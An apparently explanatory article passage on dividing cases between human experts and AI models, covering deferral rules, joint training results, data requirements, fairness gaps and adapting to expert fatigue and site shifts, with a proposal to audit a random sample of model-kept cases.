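The curve can also show when a better AI changes the best way to divide statements between people and the AI. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and access to the web, the AI alone was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The predicted best policy still gave people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but this raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The real gain may be even smaller. People had beaten an unsure GPT-4o partly because they could search the web and it couldn't, and a person's search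 may not help as much if the model is still unsure after searching. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's "wrong" answers, they also found that the official label was incorrect or ambiguous in 12.

### Training the model for the team

Joint training changes the model to suit a human who takes over some cases. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, apply a similar idea when the human decides whether to accept the AI's recommendation. They assume that the person accepts it if the AI's confidence is at least

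c = a − λ / (1 + β)

and otherwise solves the case alone. Here a is the person's accuracy, λ is the cost of the person's effort and β is the penalty for a wrong decision, when a right one is worth 1. If the person is always right, effort costs 0.5 and the penalty is 1, then c is 75%. Below that level, the AI's accuracy makes no difference to the team, so the model can sacrifice it to become more useful above 75%.

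Bansal and colleagues trained two types of model on six datasets to maximise the team's expected value, which they calculated from the model's own probabilities. This value rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons with ordinary training. But when they scored the decisions by actual outcomes, the team did worse in 9 of the 12, including all eight on real data about loans, reoffending and deaths in hospital. On one set of credit records, the simpler model's accuracy fell from 73% to 48%.

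The two scores differ because the first rewards a model for being more confident in a right answer even if the person would have accepted that answer anyway, so a model can improve this score without making any better decisions. Bansal and colleagues found the same mismatch when they searched exhaustively for the best model on simplified data, so poor optimisation can't fully explain it. An institution should judge any trained policy by its right and wrong decisions on new cases, not by the quantity that training improved.

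### Data, staff and fairness

The higher-confidence rule needs no past cases, although recalibration does. A trained policy needs a human answer and a true outcome for every case it learns from. If a clinic sorts its lesions into 20 kinds and collects 100 answers from its dermatologists on each, using 2,000 labelled lesions in total, its estimate of their accuracy on each kind would typically be within 4 percentage points of the true figure. If the dermatologists were right 80% of the time on one kind and the model 84%, the clinic still couldn't be sure which was better. Estimating the accuracy of ten dermatologists separately would take 20,000 answers.

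Joint training can use limited data more efficiently than separate estimates because it trains one network instead of two. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, Mozannar and Sontag's method scored 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for "compare confidence". But a jointly trained system must be retrained whenever the institution wants a newer model. With separate estimates, the institution can keep its records of human accuracy and replace only the model's estimate.

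A policy trained on one group of doctors may also not suit new staff. Tailor and colleagues train a policy on many people so that it can adapt to someone it has never worked with. Existing staff also change. In the study by Jain and colleagues, as fact-checkers gained experience, assistance that included the AI's opinion began to make them less accurate, and evidence from the AI's searches without its opinion stopped helping. A division of labour that suits beginners may therefore need revising within months.

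A policy can also treat groups more unequally than either the human or the model does alone. On the tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless posts in African-American English were flagged than other harmless posts. The gap was 23 percentage points for the model and 3 for a simulated human, but 45 when "compare confidence" divided the work between them. Joint training did not significantly reduce this gap. A fixed rule could produce a similar effect, so an institution should check error rates by group under either method.

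### When people or cases change

Human accuracy can change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. A standard deferral policy learns the radiologists' average accuracy over the whole day, so it hands them too many cases when they are tired and too few when they are fresh.

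Mou and colleagues give the policy a memory of whether the human's recent answers were right. They tested it on photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell as that of three real crowd workers had. The standard policy scored between 90.4% and 93.9%, and adding the memory raised scores by 0.9 to 3.3 points. When they replayed the workers' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but each worker had given only 200 answers, and the smallest gain could be due to chance. They chose workers whose accuracy drifted, so the benefit would be smaller with steadier people.

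Most of the gain came from learning when accuracy usually falls. Removing all feedback about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points in the main test. Feedback helped more when a simulated expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. The higher-confidence rule would adapt to tiredness only if tired people reported less confidence, which these experiments did not measure.

A trained policy has more trouble when the cases change. In the earlier example of a model that became overconfident at a new site, a policy trained at the original site would leave every case to the model. The policy's accuracy would therefore fall from 90% to 70%, as the higher-confidence rule's did.

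But the policy would also hide the problem. Under the rule, the clinic could notice that disagreements had become more common, but with the policy the human never sees the cases that the model keeps, so there are no disagreements to count. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely hands over cases also can't detect that a person has improved.

A clinic can fix both problems by sending the human a random sample of the cases that the model would normally keep. A 10% sample of 1,000 such cases would add 100 readings, compared with the 1,000 that the higher-confidence rule would require. Disagreements in the sample would rise from about 26 to 38, while chance alone would typically move the number by 4 or 5. The clinic would then have to find out whether the human or the model was right in those cases before it retrained the policy.
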